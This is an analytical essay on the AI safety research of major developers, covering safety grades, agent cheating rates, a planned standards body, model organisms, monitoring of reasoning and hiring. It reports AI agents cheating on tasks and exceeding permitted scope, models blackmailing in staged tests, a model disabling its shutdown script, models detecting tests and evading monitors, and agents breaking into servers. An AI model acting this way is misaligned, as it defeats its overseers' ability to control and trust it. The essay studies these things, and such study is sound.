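This doesn't prove that larger teams make models safer, because the grades partly measure the teams. The four indicators for Existential Safety include published safety research and support for outside researchers. The panel said the three leaders scored above the rest there only because of their stronger records in these two areas. It also raised Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades for safety frameworks slightly because the two companies had dedicated safety teams. A company can therefore improve its score by hiring researchers who publish, even if their work never changes a model.

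Removing Existential Safety hardly changes the ranking. Averaging the other five letter grades gives Anthropic 2.80, OpenAI 2.26, Google DeepMind 2.14 and Meta 1.26. Alibaba moves ahead of Z.ai, but their scores were already almost identical. This is only a partial correction, since safety staff also write most of the frameworks, test reports and disclosures that count towards the other grades.

Current Harms is a better test of the models themselves, because it includes their results on safety benchmarks. Here Z.ai and Alibaba are only one step behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta. Chinese rules may have helped by requiring companies to test and filter their chatbots' answers, though DeepSeek faces the same rules and received a D-. The panel judged that DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the others on the benchmarks.

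Even this subject is an imperfect measure. It covers privacy, watermarking, military use and wrongful-death lawsuits. Companies with many users are more likely to face such lawsuits, which may have lowered the grades of OpenAI and Google DeepMind relative to smaller companies. xAI got an F partly because Grok produced sexualised images of real people.

Axios points out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. A panel less worried about extinction would probably have graded Mistral's approach higher, but it would have found Mistral's benchmark results harder to dismiss.

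### Cheating by AI agents

Tests of model behavior avoid some of the circularity in the Index. Gray Swan, a security startup, ran agents through 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) and found that how often they cheated on their tasks varied very widely.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
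| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The first four results fit the idea that larger safety teams produce better-behaved models, but the last one doesn't. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon and more often than Grok 4.7, although Google has one of the three largest safety organisations. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper models, and the company may have put less effort into training this one to follow rules, or may have fixed the problem in the next generation. If a new generation can make that much difference, xAI might also improve quickly.

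Meta's earlier tests of agent misalignment support the same conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as badly as Muse Spark, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models took no harmful actions. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, but that research improves its models only if the people who train them use the results.

OpenAI's result is also hard to explain by staffing alone. The company lost many of its senior safety researchers between 2024 and 2026, yet its model cheated least. Some of those researchers' earlier work may still be useful, and engineers outside the safety team may have done much of the other work to reduce cheating, because cheating also puts off customers. A low cheating rate is also weak evidence about whether a model would strategically deceive its developers.

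Large teams haven't eliminated cheating either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking ability, counting any action that went beyond the permitted scope or that the rules explicitly banned. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute treated its figures as minimums because the automated monitor that read each model's reasoning and actions could miss cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway.

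Those rates are higher than Gray Swan's for newer models from the same two companies. The models may have improved, but the tests also differed, so the lower rates don't establish that they did. The available evidence suggests that a very small safety team is a warning sign about a company's models, though having a large team doesn't guarantee that the models are safe.

### What small teams can borrow

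A small developer can reuse safety work that others have published. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written as if by an imaginary developer and draws on the EU code, California's SB 53 and the policies of existing companies. One or two people could probably adapt it to their company in a few weeks. A shortage of researchers alone therefore doesn't plausibly explain why Mistral, DeepSeek and others have no published framework.

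Tests are also available. The newer edition of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers agents that change as they expand their own memories and tools, and agents that interact on social networks. It also adds remedies, including a method that uses attackers and defenders to improve repairs of software flaws. Signatories of the EU code acknowledge the benefits of sharing such methods and the computing systems needed to run them.

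Using a borrowed test properly is the harder part. Evaluators have to find out the full extent of a model's abilities, which may require better instructions, extra tools or additional training. If the test software breaks, or the model refuses to answer, a dangerous model may get a low score and look safe. The EU code therefore calls for engineers who can inspect the results and fix such problems. xAI relies heavily on public tests, and the Index's panel criticised its weak efforts to bring out its models' full abilities.

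Public tests also become less useful when models learn to recognise them, as Meta's Muse Spark often did. A developer therefore needs some private tests, particularly for weapons, where publishing the best questions and answers could help an attacker. Somebody has to write these tests and replace them as the models improve.

A company can't find out what is going wrong in its own training by reading published papers, so an employee still has to notice the problem and persuade the training team to fix it. A company can also quickly copy a rival's danger threshold, but it still has to give someone the authority to delay the release of a model that crosses it.

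Borrowing therefore helps most with frameworks, filters and standard tests, and much less with new kinds of failure, which are the main reason to employ researchers who study future systems.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that could make some of this borrowing easier. Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies discussed the idea before Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

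Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had publicly suggested a similar body in July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Unlike FINRA, which answers to a government regulator, SAFA would start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

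The companies had first wanted federal oversight, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives the most detailed account. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

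SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices. Its planners are still discussing whether it should test models itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this testing, but some planners doubt that the centre has enough resources.

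Clear standards and a list of qualified auditors could save a small developer a lot of work. But 李 reports that the first round of assessments will probably not include Meta and many developers of open models, although SAFA could include them later if their models become capable enough. At first, then, the assessments would mainly cover companies that already have large safety teams.

Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could keep competitors out, especially developers of open models. If its rules assume a staff of 200, a company with ten safety employees may be unable to comply even when its models are no more dangerous than a larger company's. But rules that any small team could easily meet might be too weak for the most capable models. Basing the requirements on each model's abilities would help, but SAFA would then need its own reliable way to measure them.

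SAFA's independence is another problem. Mills describes distrust of outside evaluators who have close ties to AI companies or share their funders. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the head of METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. Her experience would be valuable, but appointing her would do little to reassure people with that concern. The three companies hope to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 but have not decided who can join.

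## Which research approaches the three large employers published

Between January 2022 and July 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published 80 papers on how to build safe AI systems. Fifty of them were about human feedback or mechanistic interpretability. Delaney and colleagues made this count in September 2024, partly to help outside funders avoid paying for work that the companies would do anyway. They also predicted which subjects the companies would continue to neglect, and those predictions can now be checked against two more years of research.

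### The 80 papers

Delaney and colleagues compared earlier research agendas, consulted experts and settled on eleven research approaches. They looked through the three companies' websites and searched a large preprint server for titles with safety-related terms. They counted a paper if one of the companies had put it on its website or employed its first author, and assigned each paper to the one approach that fitted it best.

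| Approach | Aim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to acquire power | 3 |
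| Honest AI | Get a model to report accurately what it believes | 3 |
| Safety by design | Replace today's methods with ones that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Study models with deliberately planted flaws | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned | 0 |

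The companies may have been working on a subject even where the count is zero. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests of whether AI agents cooperate. The search missed this work, partly because a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contains no safety term. The figure for robustness is probably too low as well. A paper explaining how a model resists attacks can help attackers, so companies can justify not publishing it.

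Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and without them interpretability would have been a minor subject. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 papers, but their corrected total is 19, so Anthropic's share was between 63% and 74%.

### What the companies stood to gain

Delaney and colleagues judged each approach by whether it would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulations or make its products more useful. Human feedback did well on all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult people, which protects the company's reputation, and helps stop it from producing hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which the law may forbid. Above all, it makes the product more useful. A raw language model only continues a text, whereas one trained on people's preferences is meant to infer what the user wants.

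These benefits come mainly from the methods that already work. The same category includes debate between AI systems and iterated distillation and amplification. In iterated distillation and amplification, a person works with many copies of a trusted AI system, and developers train a stronger system to imitate the whole team, then repeat the process. Neither this method nor debate was ready for use in a product, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to put more effort into the simpler methods. The 31 papers may therefore include little research on supervising systems more capable than people.

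Model organisms did badly on every criterion. Customers don't ask for them, and news that a company has deliberately built a deceptive model could frighten the public. Convincing evidence of deception might lead to new regulation. It could also increase the company's legal liability, since a court may be more likely to find it negligent if it knew about a danger. And researchers learn little about making a better product from a simple model with a planted flaw.

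The analysis deliberately left out what founders and employees care about. Delaney and colleagues thought it was unclear how a general concern about AI risk would affect which subjects companies chose to research, and they expected profit to matter more as the stakes grew. This was a reasonable simplification, but it was likely to work worst for Anthropic.

### Model organisms became routine

Delaney and colleagues expected three subjects to lag: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They were wrong about model organisms, which are models with planted flaws. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists at least seven studies from March 2025 to March 2026 that built or reused such models, including the 56 in *AuditBench*.

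The models also became useful for testing safety audits. Anthropic audits its models before release, and in January 2026 Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an audit would catch a model that was trying to sabotage the company. They trained three models to attempt sabotage and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and raised no false alarms. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers had not trained the three models to hide what they were doing. But a company can't find out whether its audit works without misaligned models to try it on, so even a purely commercial developer has a reason to build them.

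By October, Anthropic was automating parts of this work. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) say their study continues the company's earlier work on model organisms, and argue that human testers alone will not keep up as models improve.

Researchers at the other two companies also studied the subject, and much of their work concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in general. In the original experiment, GPT-4o was trained to write insecure code and then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, co-wrote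 the paper.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, made the effect easier to study. Earlier misaligned models had 32 billion parameters and gave coherent answers only 67% of the time. The new ones were coherent 99% of the time and could be as small as half a billion parameters, so a researcher with little computing power could experiment on them. Turner and Soligo did the work as fellows of MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers. Counting papers by the first author's employer would probably have left theirs out, which suggests that Delaney and colleagues' method now misses more of the companies' work than it did in 2024.

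The forecast seems to have failed because Anthropic treated alarming results as a reason to publish. *Agentic Misalignment* placed ordinary models in staged situations where some resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic wrote in it that it wanted to give early warning of future harm. A member of its alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". Delaney and colleagues had correctly seen that such research could encourage regulation. They counted this as a drawback for the company, but some of the people doing the research considered it a benefit. They also allowed that Anthropic might continue the research against its apparent interests, so their error was mainly about how far the work would spread.

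### Multi-agent safety and safety by design

The prediction about multi-agent safety has held up much better, at least at Anthropic. Only one of the more than 60 posts on the company's alignment blog from October 2024 to July 2026 is mainly about how AI agents behave together. It compares single agents with "AI organizations", teams of agents that share a goal, and finds that the teams' solutions were more effective but less aligned. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly digest of research papers, attributes this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does a small part of the job and none treats the ethics of the whole as its own concern. Only switching to a different underlying model improved the teams' ethics much.

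It is worrying that few studies have followed up on this result, because companies now run agents in large groups. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were working as a group. Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant as agents spread, but they also saw an obstacle. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to assign fault, so no single company has a strong reason to prevent it. That argument doesn't apply to groups made up entirely of one company's agents, and company research on the subject may grow there first.

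Safety by design means looking for an alternative to *deep learning*, the method of training many-layered networks that all the leading models depend on. Delaney and colleagues describe three candidates. One is to build systems with a mathematical proof that their risk is below some limit. Another is agent foundations. The third is to copy the human brain closely enough that the system shares human values and ways of reasoning. Developers would have to give up methods that make them money for systems that might at first be less capable.

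Anthropic has published nothing of this kind on its alignment blog. Its nearest work changes how a model stores dangerous knowledge. In a December 2025 study, researchers confined such knowledge to certain parameters so that they could remove it after training. In a July 2026 study, researchers put it in separate modules that a developer can switch on or off, perhaps for approved users only. Both methods build a safeguard into the model from the start, which is an advantage over a filter added later. But the models are still products of deep learning, and nobody has proved anything about how they will behave, so this work is better described as unlearning.

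Google DeepMind may be supporting safety by design by funding outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company's fund for external research distributes $5 million to $15 million a year and that "robust safety guarantees" is one of its priorities. The Institute's list of the fund's priorities does not include multi-agent safety. The topics listed for Anthropic's fellowship and those listed for the mentoring that Anthropic and OpenAI staff offer through MATS both include model organisms, but neither list includes safety by design or multi-agent safety.

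### The predicted increases

Delaney and colleagues also expected the companies to do somewhat more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They were right about Anthropic and seem to have been right about OpenAI, whose list of safety projects includes oversight and control. The 2024 count included no papers on control. Anthropic has since published methods for attacking its own control measures, a collection of misbehaviour that AI monitors tend to miss, and a study of models that might quietly do poor work on safety research. On honesty, it has tested lie detectors on a range of deliberately dishonest models.

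Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would study power-seeking more once real systems began to show it. Anthropic now publishes reports on unintended actions by Claude, including cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Most of these aren't clear examples of power-seeking, but companies do seem to study a danger more once their own products display it.

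They also predicted that AI would help with the research, but wrote that there was "still a long way to go" before it could automate most fields. In an Anthropic study from April 2026, AI agents proposed ideas and ran their own experiments on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agents outperformed human researchers and recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner then gave agents ten known faults to correct, such as flattery and deception, and the agents' best training methods significantly reduced these faults.

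Both studies chose problems where a computer can score the results. If automated researchers make such problems much cheaper to work on, companies may neglect other problems even more, including much of agent foundations.

### How the three agendas differ

All three companies want to know whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well elsewhere, but they rely on different evidence.

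Anthropic's research is the most varied. In November 2026 its website listed 51 articles under alignment, 38 from the frontier red team and 35 under interpretability. These totals are only a rough measure of effort, but interpretability no longer stands out as it did in the 2024 count.

OpenAI relies more on reading what a model writes while it thinks. According to Frontier Voices, a website that summarises the views of AI leaders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this in October 2025 as the company's main interpretability strategy. The strategy works only if OpenAI neither rewards nor penalises part of that reasoning during training. ChatGPT therefore shows users only a summary, because their reactions to the full reasoning would become feedback on it. Pachocki called the approach "somewhat fragile".

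Anthropic's experiments provide evidence for and against this strategy. In April 2025 its researchers found that reasoning models don't always mention what influenced their answers. That October, a different team tried to train models to pursue a harmful task without giving themselves away, but monitors that read both the reasoning and the final output still caught them. So the method worked on the models of that time, but Tomek Korbak later investigated why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models, which suggests that it may not keep working.

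The Future of Life Institute's reviewers questioned the emphasis on both interpretability and written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". This is a fair warning about what a company does after it catches a model misbehaving, but it overlooks some published work on prevention, such as Anthropic's study of *inoculation prompting*. When some training examples show a model cheating on programming tests, the researchers add an instruction to those examples telling the model to cheat. The model then doesn't learn to cheat without being asked.

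### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind made the most explicit change of direction. At the start of December 2025, its mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would instead work on whatever seemed most likely to make the arrival of AGI go well, using any method that worked. Nanda, who leads the team, had been moving this way for some time and had already given up hope of full reverse-engineering when he recorded a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin that July.

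The team's experience with *sparse autoencoders* was a large part of the reason. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the numbers inside a model as a mixture of a few features, chosen from a very long list. Researchers scored these tools on how accurately they could reconstruct the original numbers from a given number of features. The team spent much of 2024 improving those scores, but nobody knew how useful a better score was. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

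The team then tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from their features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. Simpler techniques worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. The team decided that this was useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

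The other main example came from Anthropic. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers compared the model's internal activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user. They subtracted the difference while the model was working, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The true rate may be higher, since the correction was only partial. Nanda argued that a very simple subtraction had made the safety test useful again, while years of work on complete explanations had contributed nothing to it.

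The team now starts with a distant goal, such as preventing future models from noticing tests, and picks a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in today's models that should indicate progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

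The team admits that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly by spotting models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that lies more carefully. One commenter on the post argued that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their discoveries would be used, and that asking every project for a practical benefit steers people away from important science. The team conceded that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much open-ended research to keep. But they argue that researchers are already drawn to such work because they enjoy it, so the next researcher to choose a subject should probably choose something practical.

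Both sides could be right if different employers do different research. As Delaney and colleagues point out, universities are well suited to interpretability because much of it doesn't need the largest models. A company has an advantage in studying problems that appear only in its newest models, like Sonnet's awareness of tests. If universities copy the companies' priorities, nobody will be left to do the slow work.

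The turn also leaves Google DeepMind and Anthropic closer in approach than they might seem. Jack Lindsey, the Anthropic researcher whose team worked on the Sonnet audit, follows curiosity for longer and uses measurable tasks mainly to check a result at the end, but the post praises his team's work as pragmatic, too. By the end of 2025, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) treated the approach as a separate research agenda and listed Nanda and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people associated with it.

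The two companies disagree more clearly about model organisms, which Anthropic has made a standard tool. Google DeepMind's team considers them so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that real systems don't share. It accepts them for testing something important, such as whether auditors can uncover a hidden goal, but wants a better justification than it would for research on a current model.

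### Citations and the neglect of models in use

The companies' research receives far more attention than its quantity would suggest. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, covering the three large employers, Meta, Microsoft and six leading American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each got credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

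On this basis, the five companies produced 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations. The three large employers received 48%, although the figure for Google DeepMind includes the rest of Google. These totals cover all generative AI papers. Among the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than every university.

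Citations measure attention, not quality or originality, and researchers may cite a company's paper because its model is widely used. The count probably understates OpenAI's lead, since it seems to have missed the company's best-known paper on training from human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. It also doesn't show whether this attention, or the companies' hiring, changed what other researchers chose to study.

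Strauss and colleagues also asked which stage of a model's life the research dealt with. Company papers increasingly concerned alignment and testing before release. Only 4% covered the high-risk uses and effects of deployed models, compared with 6% of university papers. Delaney and colleagues couldn't have found this gap, because they excluded research on deployed models.

| Subject | Papers from six universities | Papers from five companies |
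|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Across the whole sample, the universities wrote a little over two papers for each company paper, and on medicine and misinformation they wrote about six for each. The companies wrote almost as many papers as the universities on accuracy, which is also the subject on this list that most obviously makes a chatbot easier to sell. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although lawsuits had already made both public issues.

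The exact numbers may be off, because Strauss and colleagues found these papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, which every large chatbot company does constantly. So the figures are much better evidence of what companies publish than of what they work on. They blame the gaps in published research on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the commercial one is easier to believe for subjects like copyright and addiction, where a company's own research could be used against it in court.

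Anthropic has published more on models in use since then. In February 2025, a month before the data end, it announced its Safeguards Research Team to work on risks after release. But the team has mostly studied misuse and attempts to get around safeguards, rather than bad medical advice or emotional dependence.

Outside researchers can't easily fill this gap, because the companies hold the records of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues propose graded access. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would get some legal protection in return, since the records could show bias or manipulation unknown to outsiders.

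## Did concentrated hiring shape the research agenda?

The three large employers may have influenced the whole field's research as well as their own staff's publications. According to this explanation, they hired people to run experiments on existing language models, and newcomers learned the skills needed for those jobs. Other approaches, especially agent foundations, then lost researchers and eventually funding.

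Few people have made exactly this argument in print. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, comes closest. His *What just happened?* (2026) argues that work at the three companies stretched the term "alignment research" to cover much of what makes models more capable. One example is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. Some researchers who cared about alignment joined because a model that can look things up might be more honest, and ChatGPT later grew out of the project.

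Ngo thinks researchers accepted such reasoning too easily, partly because the companies offered money, prestige and closeness to power, and he counts his own move to OpenAI as an example. He writes mainly about motives and gives no hiring figures. But his account suggests that hiring could have affected the research agenda, because if the most attractive jobs involve improving language models, people will find reasons to regard that work as alignment.

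### Training for the available jobs

The best evidence for the hiring explanation comes from the programmes that train new researchers. In early 2024 the mentoring programme MATS interviewed 31 researchers, funders and other senior people for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. MATS divided researchers into "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and learn from the results; "Connectors", who develop new ideas linking theory to experiments; and "Amplifiers", who mostly manage and communicate.

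Interviewees at the leading AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong background in machine learning, because they had more experiments planned than people to run them. They also expected very strong software skills. Ngo recalls that around 2018, by contrast, DeepMind's safety team had trouble recruiting and mainly hired people without conventional machine-learning backgrounds.

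MATS selects for similar skills. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, and it made about 120 offers. MATS has published the formula it used to score applicants to its empirical track:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical mark, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so engineering accounted for 28% of the total score and mathematics for 7%. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1 for people whose experience directly matched the projects they applied to, by 0.85 for adjacent experience and by 0.6 for distant experience. A perfect research mark with distant experience therefore counted the same as a mark of 60% with directly matching experience.

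This is a sensible way to find people who can finish a project in 12 weeks, but it favours people who already work on the mentors' subjects. MATS has a separate theory track, so mathematicians can still get in.

Many of the mentors work at the companies. By the time MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it had trained 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors. It named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI first among the mentors' employers, and also named the UK's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits. A company's interests can pass from one group of trainees to the next. According to MATS, Nina Panickssery joined its summer 2023 cohort under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and wrote a prize-winning paper on steering a language model through its internal activations. She then went to work for Anthropic and later mentored several MATS cohorts.

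Anthropic's own fellowship is more directly connected to hiring. It has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, each for four months. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects that fit the company's priorities, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. Over 65% of fellows have published their work, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined Anthropic full time to work on safety. If that rate held for all 200, about 70 would join, more than the 40 full-time equivalents that the September 2025 list gave for the company's entire safety staff.

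It is harder to find out where MATS fellows go. About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded startups, where they can choose their own subjects. But MATS doesn't give a reliable figure for how many work at the three companies. Its late-2025 survey had 123 respondents, who were probably more successful than the average fellow, and its employer categories overlap.

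A few trainees go on to make models more capable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found three early alumni who described their work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. By a rough 2025 estimate, about 30 of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

These programmes clearly affect what their fellows work on for a few months. It is less clear that they lead fellows to research they wouldn't have chosen anyway, because someone who applies to be mentored by an Anthropic researcher probably already likes that kind of research. Small nonprofits, like the companies, wanted Iterators, and they had little use for Connectors because most of them had grown up around one founder's ideas. One reader of the MATS report said that asking organisations how many Connectors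 they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

### What happened to agent foundations

In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting with its agent-foundations team. Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. He said the decision, and then the search for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time that year.

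Supporters of the team set up a network called AFFINE to apply for money on behalf of several former members. It received fairly small amounts, and one supporter complained in the comments on MIRI's newsletter that the work still had no new home.

These losses were large for such a small subject. The September 2025 list of safety organisations shows only eight full-time equivalents at active groups classed as agent foundations, about 1% of the field, and ten at MIRI before the closure. These rough estimates exclude people working alone, but they suggest that MIRI ended more agent-foundations jobs than all the remaining groups provided.

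Company hiring doesn't seem to have caused this. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group whose money MIRI would handle, but decided against both. A MIRI employee explained that the leaders didn't have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though the employee thought it was good that such work existed. Nobody in the discussion said a company had hired the team away.

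The companies may also have contributed by improving their models so quickly that slow theoretical work seemed likely to come too late. But this worry, too, existed at MIRI by 2015, when very few companies were hiring alignment researchers. According to a commenter on an earlier essay in Ngo's series, Yudkowsky has said that he did his crying in 2015, meaning that he already expected superintelligence to come before a solution to alignment.

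Researchers who know the subject disagree about how much the field lost. In the same discussion, a contributor to an early agent-foundations result called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the AI systems companies are building now. Another commenter doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a simple theory. Ngo replied that people could have said the same of physics before Newton or of life before Darwin. Someone else pointed out that only a few people had seriously tried to find such a theory, compared with the enormous effort put into improving deep learning.

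The small number of researchers in agent foundations is equally consistent with two explanations. The field may have failed because it had so few researchers, in which case hiring in other areas could be part of the reason. Or it may have had few researchers because it wasn't producing much, in which case the companies reached the same conclusion about it as everyone else.

### Models, funders and disappointing results

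Language models gave researchers something to experiment on, whoever employed them. Anthropic made this argument in its first paper, in 2021, which Ngo quotes. The paper said that earlier alignment research had been narrow or speculative, and that for a long time this was excusable because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation". Anthropic had a commercial reason to say so, and Ngo objects that the company was building a capable assistant in order to have something to align. But a university researcher with no stake in Anthropic could reasonably have chosen the same subject.

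Researchers also influenced their employers' plans. Around 2019, DeepMind's leaders mostly expected AGI to come from agents that learned in simulated worlds, and the company paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Then Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, joined and helped persuade the company to pursue language models, arguing that language alone contained much of what a model needed to know. He started DeepMind's first large language model in 2020 and later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback.

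Paul Christiano's career followed a similar order. He wrote several agent-foundations papers, argued in 2016 for working on prosaic AI, and then joined OpenAI. The job may have helped spread ideas he already had.

Philanthropists preferred much the same research as the companies. Benjamin Todd (2024), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, reported that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from one foundation, Good Ventures, and that most agent-foundations work did not meet its bar for funding. The grants went through Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they wanted more proposals in a few existing directions rather than many speculative new ones.

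So a theorist who couldn't find a job at a company couldn't count on a grant either. Funders may have followed the companies, reached the same view separately, or influenced the companies. The two groups know each other well. Joe Carlsmith, for instance, worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help define how its Claude models should behave.

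Some ambitious research programmes may have produced too little to keep attracting people. *Have we already lost?*, an essay from early 2026, says that ambitious interpretability and several mathematical approaches to alignment had not paid off in a big way. The essay is also pessimistic about the companies, so its author had no obvious reason to understate the results of research programmes that competed with theirs.

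### Safety papers at three conferences

If hiring shaped the field, its effects should appear in work by people the companies don't employ. A 2026 project makes it possible to look for them in all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, from 2019 until mid-2026. The project used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as being about AI safety, a neighbouring subject such as fairness or hallucinations, or AI in general. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety papers.

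Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of these papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. That adds up to 232, about a tenth of the safety papers, or less if some have authors from two of the companies. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107. MATS led the most papers, 48, but the compilers credited a fellowship programme with leading a paper even if the authors mentioned it only in their acknowledgements. Some of those 48 may have had company mentors.

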